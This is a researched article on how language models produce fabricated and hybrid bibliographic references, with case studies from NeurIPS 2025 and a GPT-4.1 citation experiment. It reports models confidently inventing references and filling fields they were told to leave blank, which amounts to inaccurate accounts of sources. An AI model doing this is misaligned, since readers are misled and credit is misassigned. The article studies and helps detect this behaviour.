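# References that mix real authors and journals with invented titles: what they show about language models and how to detect them

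## What a partly fabricated reference is

A reference is the entry in a scholarly text that lets a reader find a work the author relied on. Its fields give the authors, title, year and venue (a journal, conference or publisher), usually a volume and page numbers, and often an identifier, a code that points to that one work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such entries, but some of the entries match no existing work. Many of these false references attach a real researcher or a real journal to a paper that nobody wrote.

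Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently and how often they buy and how much they spend. GPT-4.1 returned a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV is customer lifetime value). No such article exists, but Niimi traced several pieces of the reference to real publications.

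| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B.; Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a 2007 article with Vijay Mahajan. Both initials are wrong, and Niimi gives no source for the other two names. |
| Title, opening | "RFM and CLV: Using" | Fader, Hardie and Lee's 2005 article "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" |
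| Title, remainder | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | Nothing |
| Venue | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
| Year, volume, pages | 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10 | Nothing |

Both of the real articles appeared in a different journal, the *Journal of Marketing Research*. The entry is still plausible. The surnames are those of consumer researchers, the title sounds like a follow-up to a known paper, and the volume number is about right, since the cited journal had reached volume 14 by 2013.

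### Hybrid, corrupted and wholly fabricated references

The RFM entry is a hybrid reference, one in which the work does not exist but parts of the entry, such as an author or a journal, are real. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), which examined reference lists from computing education conferences and journals, gives a shorter example. A 2025 paper credits Andrew Luxton-Reilly with "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", in the 2020 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium. The symposium is real, and so is Luxton-Reilly, who is one of Denny's co-authors. But the title appears nowhere in the literature, and no article in those proceedings starts on the page given.

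A corrupted reference points to a real work but has one or more fields that are too wrong to be ordinary slips. Denny and colleagues found a reference that gave the correct title, conference and identifier for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" but credited the paper to three prominent scholars who did not write it.

People make ordinary slips when they copy and type references. One entry for a brain-imaging paper with six authors leaves out two from the middle of the list. Such errors are old and common. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, cite earlier surveys that found inaccuracies in 4% to 48% of references in peer-reviewed journals. Occasionally a slip creates a fictional author. Agaimy (2025), in *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT*, recalls "Dr.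 O. Úplavici", whose dates are given as 1887 to 1938. "O úplavici" is Czech for "On dysentery", and somebody had mistaken a paper's title for its author's name.

A wholly fabricated reference names no real author, work or venue. Clear examples are hard to find. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that only 2% of the non-existent articles in its sample were attributed to non-existent journals. The share was higher for book chapters. Of the chapters that the older model in the test invented, 57% were attributed to non-existent books, though the sample included only ten chapters from that model. A reference to such a chapter is wholly fabricated only if its author is also invented.

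Researchers define these categories differently. Walters and Wilder accept a work as real only if both title and authors match or nearly match, so by their rule "Programming Is Hard", listed with three false authors, is a fabrication. Niimi goes mainly by the title and would score it as a partly wrong record of a real paper. Denny and colleagues call it "hybrid", a word they reserve for real titles with false details. Of the 30 false references they confirmed, 17 are hybrids, which are corrupted references because the works exist. The invented Luxton-Reilly paper belongs with the other 13, which they describe as entirely fabricated, even though it includes real names. Fiorillo (2026), in *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, has a separate "chimeric" type for mixtures of real records but also allows plausible authors and journals in the "fully fabricated" type, so a hybrid could go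 in either.

The strictest rule comes from Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a test set for reference checkers. They compare five fields with the best record they can find and multiply the results:

S = C(title) × C(authors) × C(identifier) × C(venue) × C(year)

Each C is 1 if the field agrees with the record and 0 otherwise, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints later published in a journal. A reference is fake if no record exists or if S is 0. One wrong journal name therefore makes a reference fake, whereas Walters and Wilder would count it as a real reference with an error. Percentages from studies with such different rules cannot be compared without an explanation.

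Some entries are hard to classify by any rule. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a reference to Self-Refine, a real paper on language models. The reference has the correct identifier from arXiv, a preprint server, but its authors are invented and the words "with GPT-4" have been added to the title. İlter classes it as a fabrication, but calling it corrupted seems about as reasonable, since the identifier leads to the real paper. Another entry credits a 2023 feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", apparently after its illustrator, Pawel Jońca. İlter suspects that software took the wrong name from the web page, and leaves the entry out of the count.

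The number of false fields helps somewhat in telling a fabricated reference from a typing mistake, which usually damages only one field. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) devised a scheme with 12 codes for different outcomes. Among references that conference chairs had already confirmed as false, the ones their system caught triggered an average of 2.24 separate error codes each. Even so, as İlter points out, one cannot tell from a reference how it came about. An author writing from memory, or a reference manager with a bad source, can produce some of the same mixtures.

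### How a model writes a reference from memory

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its developers train it on web pages, books and papers by making it predict each token from the ones before, and they adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to make the right token more likely. When somebody asks for a reference and the model has no search tool, all it can draw on is the question and those parameters. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a reference made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole string is

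P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Nothing in the product measures whether the finished string corresponds to a publication.

The RFM entry can illustrate this, though nobody observed the process inside GPT-4.1. Suppose the model has written "RFM and CLV: Using". The real title continues with "iso-value curves", a rare phrase, but "customer data" is more common and fits the subject just as well. If the model writes "customer data", the title no longer belongs to any paper. The model still predicts the next words in the same way, and a marketing journal, a volume and a page range are all likely to follow.

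The layout of a reference is the easiest part for a language model to learn, because so many references share it, while the details of any one paper may appear only a few times in the training text. Correct formatting is therefore not evidence that the details are correct. All 636 references that Walters and Wilder collected from ChatGPT followed American Psychological Association style, whether they were real or invented. Both groups had the same kinds of small formatting mistakes, mostly in the capitalization of titles.

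Prediction will reproduce a reference word for word if the reference appeared often enough in training, and Niimi's experiment with a hundred references suggests that this happens. This is a simpler explanation for correct references than the one Walters and Wilder considered. They argued that if prediction were the whole explanation, one might expect every reference to be wrong, and plenty were right, so they wondered whether ChatGPT tries to recognise references and copy them exactly. Niimi also mentions that developers later use people's ratings to shape a model's answers. If "I don't know" is rated poorly, the model becomes more likely to give a confident and complete reference, even where its parameters hold very little about the paper.

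### Identifiers and databases

A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for one document, usually an article. It starts with a prefix that belongs to whoever registered it, such as 10.1145 for the Association for Computing Machinery, followed by a slash and a string for the particular item. A central system, the DOI resolver, links the code to the document's current page. PubMed, the main index of medical literature, assigns its own numbers, called PMIDs.

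A language model can imitate any of these codes, and some of those it makes up will belong to real documents. Eysenbach (2023), in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed ChatGPT for *JMIR Medical Education* and received a reference to an invented paper in that journal. The two DOIs that came with it worked but led to articles on other topics. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a 2025 test of the later model GPT-4o on psychiatric subjects, found that 64% of the DOIs given for invented references were valid and opened unrelated articles. A working DOI is therefore weak evidence that a reference is real until someone compares the title and authors on the page with those in the reference.

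Crossref makes that comparison possible for much of the literature. Publishers register DOIs through this organisation, which keeps the titles, authors, journals and dates they supply in an open database. Anyone can look up a DOI there, or search by title when the DOI is missing or wrong.

OpenAlex is a free index of scholarly works and the people, venues and institutions connected with them. It covers some material that has no Crossref DOI, so checkers often use it as a second source.

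Google Scholar is a search engine for academic writing that shows how many works cite each paper. It is often used to check whether a paper exists because it includes preprints, conference papers and technical reports that older subscription indexes tend to miss, but the check is rough. Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024), in *This Reference Does Not Exist*, marked a reference as fabricated if the first page of Google Scholar results held no exact match, and acknowledged that this may have mislabeled a few real papers. Theses and workshop papers are also often absent from the open indexes, so a failed search calls for more checking and only sometimes proves that a reference is fabricated.

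### The studies of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months medical researchers were testing its references. Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, asked it 20 medical questions and requested references after each answer. They planned to have experts rate how relevant the references were, but when they couldn't find the first six articles, they switched to checking whether the references existed.

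Of the 59 references examined, 41 did not exist. Yet 56 of the 59 named a recognised organisation or authors who had published on a related topic. When an invented article had a year, volume and page numbers that fit a known journal, those pages belonged to a different article. Asked about haloperidol for intensive care patients with delirium, ChatGPT cited a randomised, placebo-controlled trial that matched the question but did not exist.

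Other groups found the same mixture. McGowan, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Bard exhibit spontaneous citation fabrication during psychiatry literature search*, obtained 35 references from ChatGPT in March 2023. Two were real, 12 resembled actual papers but had the wrong authors, journal or year, and 21 were pastiches of several papers. This is an early but very small count of corrupted references and hybrids. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* reports a test on migraine prevention in which 66% of 115 references were to publications that do not exist, and cautions that real researchers' names made them easy to mistake for genuine ones.

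Bhattacharyya and colleagues also collected 115 references, from 30 short medical papers that they had ChatGPT write in April 2023. They found that 47% were fabricated, 46% were to real works but contained errors, and 7% were correct in every detail. Errors were most common in the numbers. The PMID was wrong in 93% of cases, and the volume and page numbers were each wrong in 64%. Two thirds of the references in papers on healthcare disparities were fabricated, compared with about a third in papers on recent advances.

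Later work most often cites the comparison by Walters and Wilder, who in the same month had two versions of ChatGPT write literature reviews on 42 subjects, from e-cigarettes to the purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5, the free version, fabricated 55% of its 222 references, while GPT-4, which only subscribers could use, fabricated 18% of its 414. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in the year, volume, issue or pages. That leaves roughly 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's both real and free of such errors.

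These figures come from models that are several generations out of date, and many people now use chatbots that search the web before they answer, which is a different task from recall. The rate also varied with the request, even for a single model. When Byun and colleagues gave GPT-4 an abstract and asked for ten papers to cite, 66% of the titles were real, but when they asked it to rewrite a discussion section and add references, 37.5% were. Fabrication did not decline steadily with newer models. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references (about 20%) in the 2025 psychiatric test.

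The biggest change is that these references now appear in published, peer-reviewed work. In 2023, researchers mostly had to prompt a chatbot to see one. Denny and colleagues found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

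## One hundred false references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025

The best-known batch of these references comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading conferences in machine learning. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers for its 2025 meeting, about a quarter of those submitted, and at least three reviewers had read each of them. In January 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that it had scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and found hundreds of false references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues published a table of 100 of them in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* and noted beside each what did and did not match a real publication. The table lists 51 affected papers, although they give the number as 51 in one place and 53 in another.

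### How GPTZero chose them

GPTZero's tool, Hallucination Check, searches the web and academic databases for the authors, title, venue and link of each reference. It flags any reference it cannot find or can only partly match. A member of the company's machine-learning team then checked every flagged reference by hand, according to Goldman's (2026) *Fortune* article, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

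The company also has a rule for telling machine errors from human ones. It blames a language model when a reference blends the titles, authors or page numbers of several real works, or contains an invented author, title, link or venue. It also blames a model when a reference to a real work paraphrases the title, guesses a first name from an initial, or adds or drops authors. It counts misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers as human errors. Shmatko and colleagues illustrate the rule with "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Under the rule, misspelling the title as "Deep leaning" is a human error, while giving the author as "Samuel LeCun Jackson" and the journal as "Science & Nature" is a machine error.

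The rule is weakest on missing authors. The company lists dropped authors among machine errors, but one of its examples of an ordinary flawed reference is also missing an author. Denny and colleagues examined 225 author errors in computing education papers and found that omissions were by far the most common. They did not count a reference as false for an omission alone.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings. Its article on NeurIPS ends with a sales pitch for Hallucination Check, and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, hired the company after an earlier scan found 50 false references in papers under review there. Anyone can still check the 100 references by searching for their titles, but the accuracy figure deserves more suspicion. The company told Goldman that the tool is more than 99% accurate, but its own article explains that the tool catches 99 of every 100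 flawed references and wrongly flags genuine ones at a higher rate than it misses flawed ones. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* includes a sceptic's doubts about applying such a figure to a whole conference. At about 42 references per paper, an average from the language-processing conferences discussed below, 4,841 papers contain some 200,000 references. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1% of them, it would produce about 2,000 false positives. The result therefore depends on manual checks by GPTZero's own staff.

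### The conference's reply

The NeurIPS board told *Fortune* that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and that working out what GPTZero's findings meant would take much more effort. The board argued that even if language models had put incorrect references into 1.1% of papers, the papers' content was not necessarily invalid. An author might have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked for it in BibTeX, a format that typesetting software uses to build reference lists. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), mocked this reply. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, objects that a false reference implies support that does not exist, prevents readers from tracing the result, and credits the wrong people.

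The board's explanation seems to fit at least one case. GPTZero's table includes "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", by Mehdi Azabou, Micah Weber, Wenlin Ma and others, with an arXiv number that leads to an unrelated article. GPTZero found no match for the title or the authors. The people who had cited it then explained that they had made an error in generating the reference and had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 preprint by Azabou and a different group of co-authors. The two references share little except the first author and perhaps the word "mine". Nobody knows how many of the other 99 are also garbled references to real papers. The effect on readers is the same either way, but garbling the reference to a paper one has read is different from letting a model supply the evidence.

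The table is also far from complete. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran their own checker over the accepted papers and estimate that about one NeurIPS 2025 paper in twenty contains at least two likely false references. They counted only works that do not exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. GPTZero's table shows two or more false references in 29 papers, 0.6% of those it scanned. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a false reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper that is missing from the table, an article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson".

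### Ansari's five categories

Ansari took the 100 references and sorted them by the way in which each departs from a genuine one.

| Category | Definition | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work: authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented elements together, such as real authors on a paper they did not write, or a real title with invented authors | 27 | 3 |
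| Identifier hijacking | A valid identifier or link that belongs to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" or "arXiv:2305.XXXX" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A title that suits the field but belongs to no real work | 1 | 63 |

Ansari coded the references alone over three days, using the text of each one and GPTZero's notes. The main code records a reference's most prominent failing, and the second code records another.

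Three of Ansari's examples show how the classification scheme works and where it is hard to apply. The first is "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", supposedly published in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* in 2020 by Mario Paolone and eight others. All nine are real people who published a paper together that year, but the reference gives the wrong title, journal, volume, issue and pages for it. Ansari classifies this hybrid reference as partial attribute corruption.

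The second specimen is in the same category but has a different fault. "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" is a real paper about a reasoning test for language models. The reference leaves out two of its authors, wrongly adds Kyle Richardson, and moves it from ICLR 2024 to EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Anyone who searches for the title will find the paper, so this is a corrupted reference. A search for Paolone's benchmark model finds no such paper. The category doesn't separate these two faults, though a reader would want to know which one had occurred.

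The third example reads in full: "Nanda, N. (2023). Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2." Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally, and Neel Nanda is a well-known researcher in the field who wrote several similar articles in 2023, but none with this title. Like the Paolone reference, this one combines real authorship with an invented title, though it has one real author instead of nine. Ansari's definition of partial corruption explicitly covers real authors on papers they did not write, yet this is the only reference with "semantic hallucination" as its main code. Perhaps this is partly because GPTZero noted only that the author "may be" Nanda.

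The identifier hijacking category also includes hybrids. Ansari's example is "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", a nonexistent paper cited with a real paper's arXiv number. Its supposed authors include Rishi Bommasani and Dan Hendrycks, both real AI researchers. The reference could have gone into at least two of the five categories because it combines a real number and real names with an invented title.

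### Recounting the hybrids

The table below sorts the same 100 references by what is real in them, based on GPTZero's notes. Each reference appears once, in the first row that fits.

| What GPTZero could match | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The title of a real paper | 12 | MuSR |
| Real authors, under a title that matches no paper | 11 | Paolone, Nanda |
| One or two real authors among others | 5 | Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese, with an unknown "Qiyang Du" |
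| Another work's identifier, or its volume and pages | 14 | The EFL paper |
| Only a title that resembles a real one | 12 | "Freematch: A simple framework for long-tailed semi-supervised learning" |
| Only the venue | 44 | "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real IEEE journal |
| Nothing | 2 | An article in the "Journal of Legal Technology" |

Rows two to four contain 30 references that pair an unmatched title with a real person or with another work's publication details. On a strict count, these are the hybrids, give or take a few, since one of them, for instance, is probably just a garbled entry for a real article on computer graphics. Ansari's main codes put them in different categories, with Paolone under partial corruption, Nanda under semantic hallucination, the EFL paper under hijacking and "Mineclip" under total fabrication. The first three rows total 28 references. Leaving out Nanda gives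 27, which is the size of Ansari's corruption category, so the two counts probably agree on those.

If a real venue is enough for a reference to count as a hybrid, the number rises to 74. The 12 references whose titles nearly match real ones could be counted as hybrids or not. For example, the real FreeMatch paper has a title very similar to the one cited but appeared at ICLR in 2023, not at NeurIPS in 2021, and the false reference may be a model's inaccurate reproduction of it.

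Most of the 12 with real titles are corrupted references like MuSR, but three join the title of one real paper to another paper's authors. "DeepFM" is a real paper on predicting which adverts people will click. The NeurIPS reference lists its authors as Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, and gives the conference and year of a different paper that those two did write. Another reference takes its title from one paper, most of its authors from a second and its arXiv number from a third.

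The strict count is probably too low. GPTZero seems to have looked for papers by the whole group of named authors, so it often recorded no match when a real researcher was listed with the wrong co-authors. One of the 44 references in the "only the venue" row is "Neural surgery for memorisation", attributed to Wenwen Chang, Tal Schuster and Yann LeCun. GPTZero noted "No author or title match", though LeCun is a famous researcher and co-wrote the *Nature* article that GPTZero uses as its example of a correct reference.

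### Does every reference fail in more than one way?

Ansari's main finding is that all 100 references show compound failure, meaning that each has at least two of the five failings. Ansari thinks this explains how the references got past reviewers, who tend to check one thing at a time, and shows that the fabrication is structured rather than random.

But the procedure gave every reference a second code, so the study could only report that 100% of them had more than one failing. The most common second code also adds very little. Of the 66 references coded as total fabrications, 50 have semantic hallucination as their second code. Every field in a total fabrication is invented, including the title, so the second code adds only that the title suits the subject, which is true of nearly any title a language model writes for a paper on that subject.

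Because only one person coded the references, we also can't measure how often another coder would have chosen the same codes. Some codes are hard to reproduce. Hijacking is the main code for four references and the second code for 29, which implies that 33 references have a valid identifier from the wrong paper. But GPTZero noted another work's arXiv or article number in 17 references, and another work's volume or pages in four more. The placeholder codes are easier to reproduce. The two main and four second codes match the six obvious cases in the table: two with "Firstname Lastname", three with an unfinished arXiv number, and one by "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang".

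The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that these references usually have several false fields. The Paolone reference has five, and the error codes that Li, Lin and Ma counted also suggest this. To show more, a study would need at least two coders who were not required to record more than one failing per reference, and a set of ordinary human errors for comparison.

### Do models default to invention?

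Ansari concludes from the 66 total fabrications that "LLMs default to invention, not corruption", but it is doubtful that all 66 are pure inventions. By definition, a total fabrication has a false venue as well as false authors and a false title, yet GPTZero identified only two nonexistent journals among the 100 references. Ansari's leading example, by Smith and Doe, names a real journal. The group also includes "Mineclip", although the people who cited it had a real paper in mind. Ansari traced another, by "Z. Zhu" and others, to an earlier preprint, apparently a draft of the same NeurIPS paper.

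The larger problem is how the sample was selected. Authors could correct or delete whatever models wrote for the 4,841 papers, and reviewers had a chance to catch what remained. GPTZero then flagged the references it could not match, judged which errors looked machine-made, and published 100 of the hundreds it had found. These steps could have raised or lowered the proportion of invented titles. A reference with a real title is easier for an author to repair, which would leave too many invented titles in the sample, but it is also easier for a reviewer to overlook, which would leave too few. No one knows which models the authors used, what they asked for, or whether the models could search the web.

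The mix was more even when Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected references directly from a model, with fabricated references and real ones with errors about equally common. They tested an old version of ChatGPT on medical topics, and the proportions may well differ for computer science and for current models. İlter adjudicated the doubtful references in 50 survey preprints on language models and judged 13 to be fabricated. Nine were mixtures that attached the subject of a real work to invented authors and an altered title or venue. On İlter's evidence, the other four could not have come from any known publication. Eleven of the 13 came from two preprints, so this too is weak evidence about models in general, but it runs against Ansari's conclusion.

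### Computing education and language processing

In the computing education study by Denny and colleagues, 17 of the 30 confirmed references have the title of a real paper, compared with 12 of GPTZero's 100. Much of the gap may come from how Denny and colleagues searched.

They started with 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021 and tried to match each to a record in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery. When a title matched, they checked whether the author list disagreed with the record, and manual screening left 225 candidates. Among the unmatched references that seemed to cite a computing education venue, they took the 239 whose titles were also missing from a second database, Semantic Scholar. They then searched by hand for all 464. A second reviewer checked those without a credible record, and they counted a reference as false only if they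 could show that it contained fabricated information. The 30 references that met this standard came from 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. One 2025 paper contained seven.

All 17 references with real titles had at least some false author names, and seven of them also had at least one correct author. (These are not the same 17 as the false references from the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium.) The search made this result almost inevitable, because a reference with a matching title became a candidate only if its authors looked wrong. The search would have missed one with the right authors and a false journal, so the result doesn't show that authors are the field models get wrong most often.

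Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, have the opposite blind spot. They examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing, and extracted about 740,000 references. They kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv and compared each title with the titles in several databases by the formula

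similarity = 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the two titles and d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. A reference became a candidate if no title in the databases reached 0.9. The MuSR reference, with its correct title and wrong authors, would score 1 and drop out at this stage.

That left 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers, which they checked by hand. They called a reference false if they could find no such paper, or if the closest one differed in at least two key details, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers. They stopped checking a paper once they found one false reference, so they counted affected papers rather than false references. They found 20 such papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28% of papers to 2.59%. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. These figures aren't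 comparable with GPTZero's 1.1% for NeurIPS or the 2.3% that Denny and colleagues report for the 2026 SIGCSE symposium, because the three groups searched so differently. The rise within the ACL study is more convincing, because the method was the same in both years.

Sakai and colleagues are also more cautious than GPTZero about blaming language models. They found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL 2024 paper. No such paper exists, but at least two real papers cite it. A language model may well have generated the original reference, but an author could have copied the entry from Google Scholar without using one.

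## One hundred references from GPT-4.1: which fields a model remembers

GPTZero found the NeurIPS references after they had already got past authors and reviewers. Researchers have to collect references directly from a model to learn what it writes before anyone intervenes. Niimi (2025) did this with GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the RFM entry, in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, and analysed the same records at greater length in 2026.

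Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent academic papers on each of 20 computer science topics, such as diffusion models and retrieval-augmented generation. The request included a template with a labelled slot for each field and an instruction to leave a slot empty if the model was unsure. Niimi then looked up all 100 records on Google Scholar, mainly by title, and scored them.

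| Score | Meaning | Records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every detail correct | 15 | "Swin Transformer", with all eight authors |
| 1 | A real paper with false details | 68 | "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention" |
| 0 | No such paper | 17 | "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data" |

The "Mega" record is a typical corrupted reference. GPT-4.1 gave the correct title and first author, Xuezhe Ma, but replaced the seven co-authors with four other names and assigned the paper to a conference that did not publish it. The "Self-Attention" record is a hybrid. Its journal, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, is real, and its first author appears to be Jannik Kossen, a machine-learning researcher.

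Corrupted references outnumber invented papers here by four to one, which counts against Ansari's conclusion that models invent papers by default. But the topics were popular and had many famous papers, and a more obscure subject might well have produced more invented papers.

### Citation counts and accuracy

Niimi attributes the differences to repetition. A paper with thousands of citations appears in thousands of reference lists, as well as in teaching materials and online discussions, so its details recur throughout the training text. Outsiders can't count those repetitions for GPT-4.1, so Niimi used each paper's Google Scholar citation count as a substitute.

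To measure accuracy more finely than a score of 0, 1 or 2 allows, Niimi compared each generated record with the real one using Sentence-BERT. This model turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Among the records that matched a real paper, similarity (1 for identical texts) had a correlation of 0.75 with the natural logarithm of the citation count, so a straight line on this scale accounts for 56% of the variation in similarity. On that line, going from 100 to 1,000 citations brings the same average gain as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The scatter around the line also shrank as citations rose, with a variance of 0.039 in the least-cited third of the records and 0.012 in the most-cited third.

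Sentence-BERT similarity is a lenient measure of a reference's accuracy. One record scores 0.829 even though it has the wrong authors, year, journal, volume and pages for the survey it correctly names, "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive".

Niimi also split the records at the median of 818 citations. Scores averaged 1.245 in the more-cited half and 0.725 in the less-cited half. That gap is probably exaggerated because the test included all 100 records, and the 17 invented papers, which have no citations, apparently went into the less-cited half with scores of 0. Without them, that half would average about 1.1 (37 points across 34 records instead of 51). The correlation of 0.75 is better evidence because it excludes the invented papers.

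### Two thresholds

Niimi next fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, after rescaling the similarities so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1. For a paper with c citations, the fitted curve is

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 ln c))

The curve reaches its halfway point, 0.5, when the exponent is zero, so ln c = 2.360 / 0.523 ≈ 4.51. This gives c = e^4.51 ≈ 91 citations, which Niimi rounds to about 90. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from assembling plausible details to recalling a particular record.

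Niimi set the upper threshold from a cluster of similarities near 1 rather than from the curve. The cluster starts when ln c reaches about 7, or roughly 1,100 citations, and Niimi used its least-cited record as the threshold. That record was "Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data", which has 1,248 citations. GPT-4.1 reproduced the record almost perfectly, including its five-digit page numbers. The paper that introduced the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model, is far above the threshold with over 75,000 citations, and GPT-4.1 listed all 12 of its authors.

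Neither number marks a sudden change, since the formula rises gradually from 0.24 at 10 citations to 0.80 at 1,248 and 0.92 at 10,000. The halfway point also depends on the worst record in the sample, because that record defines zero on the scale. In the 2025 report, Niimi rounded 4.51 up to 5 and put the turning point at "roughly 100 citations", although e^5 is 148.

The upper threshold is based on a single record, and GPT-4.1 made many mistakes above it. Niimi prints four false records for papers with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations. If the invented references were all in the less-cited half, the average scores imply that 37 of the 49 records in the more-cited half had at least one false detail. "Near-verbatim" therefore describes how similar the text is as a whole, and details such as page numbers can still be wrong.

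Both thresholds also use citation counts from October 2025, while GPT-4.1's training text ends in June 2024. Papers in fast-growing fields may have had far fewer citations when OpenAI collected that text.

### The order in which fields become reliable

For the 68 records with some false details, Niimi marked each of seven fields as right or wrong. The number of correct fields rose with the citation count (rank correlation 0.667), but the fields did not improve together.

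| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern as citations rise |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves steadily from fairly low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves steadily from fairly low counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong until about 1,000 citations |
| Venue | 0.37 | Almost always wrong until about 1,000 citations |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even at high counts |
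| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even at high counts |
| Year | 0.04 | No trend |

The order comes from the last column. Co-authors have a higher correlation than first authors, for instance, but they start to improve much later.

Niimi again explains this by repetition, this time of individual fields. People mention a paper's title and first author in many kinds of text, including web discussions, but rarely give the co-authors, journal, volume or pages outside a reference list. A model's training data therefore contains far fewer examples of those fields for the same paper, and the model more often fills them with a likely guess. GPT-4.1 guessed even though the request allowed it to leave fields empty.

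Niimi explains the years differently, proposing that the model rarely recalls when an individual paper was published and instead estimates when research on the topic was most active. The exceptions are a few landmark papers, such as the Vision Transformer paper, whose dates recur along with their titles.

Part of this ranking follows from the scoring. The field analysis included only records that Niimi could match to real papers, and the match depended mainly on the title. A record with real authors and a real journal but an unrecognisable title was counted as an invention and excluded, so titles were almost bound to look well remembered. The experiment therefore can't measure how often GPT-4.1 recalls a paper's authors and venue but not its title, which is one way a hybrid reference could arise.

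The gap between first authors and co-authors also arises partly because a first author is one name, whereas a list of co-authors counts as correct only if every name is right. If a model got each name right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a list of six entirely right only 74% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured a similar effect in newer models that could search the web. They gave the models each paper's title and first author and asked for a full entry. The first author's surname was right in 90.7% of entries, but all the surnames were right in only 79.6%.

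### The problem with years

The finding about years is the least secure of the seven. A correlation near zero means only that years are no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones. GPT-4.1 could have given the right year half the time, however often a paper was cited. Niimi even observed in the 2025 report that partly false records tend to get the first author, year and title exactly right.

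The selection of records probably lowered the correlation too. The field analysis leaves out the 15 fully correct records, most of which seem to be for highly cited papers. Because every remaining record contains an error, a famous paper whose title, authors and venue GPT-4.1 recalled correctly could be included only if a number was wrong, and that number was sometimes the year. Adding the 15 records back would probably reveal some relationship between correct years and citations.

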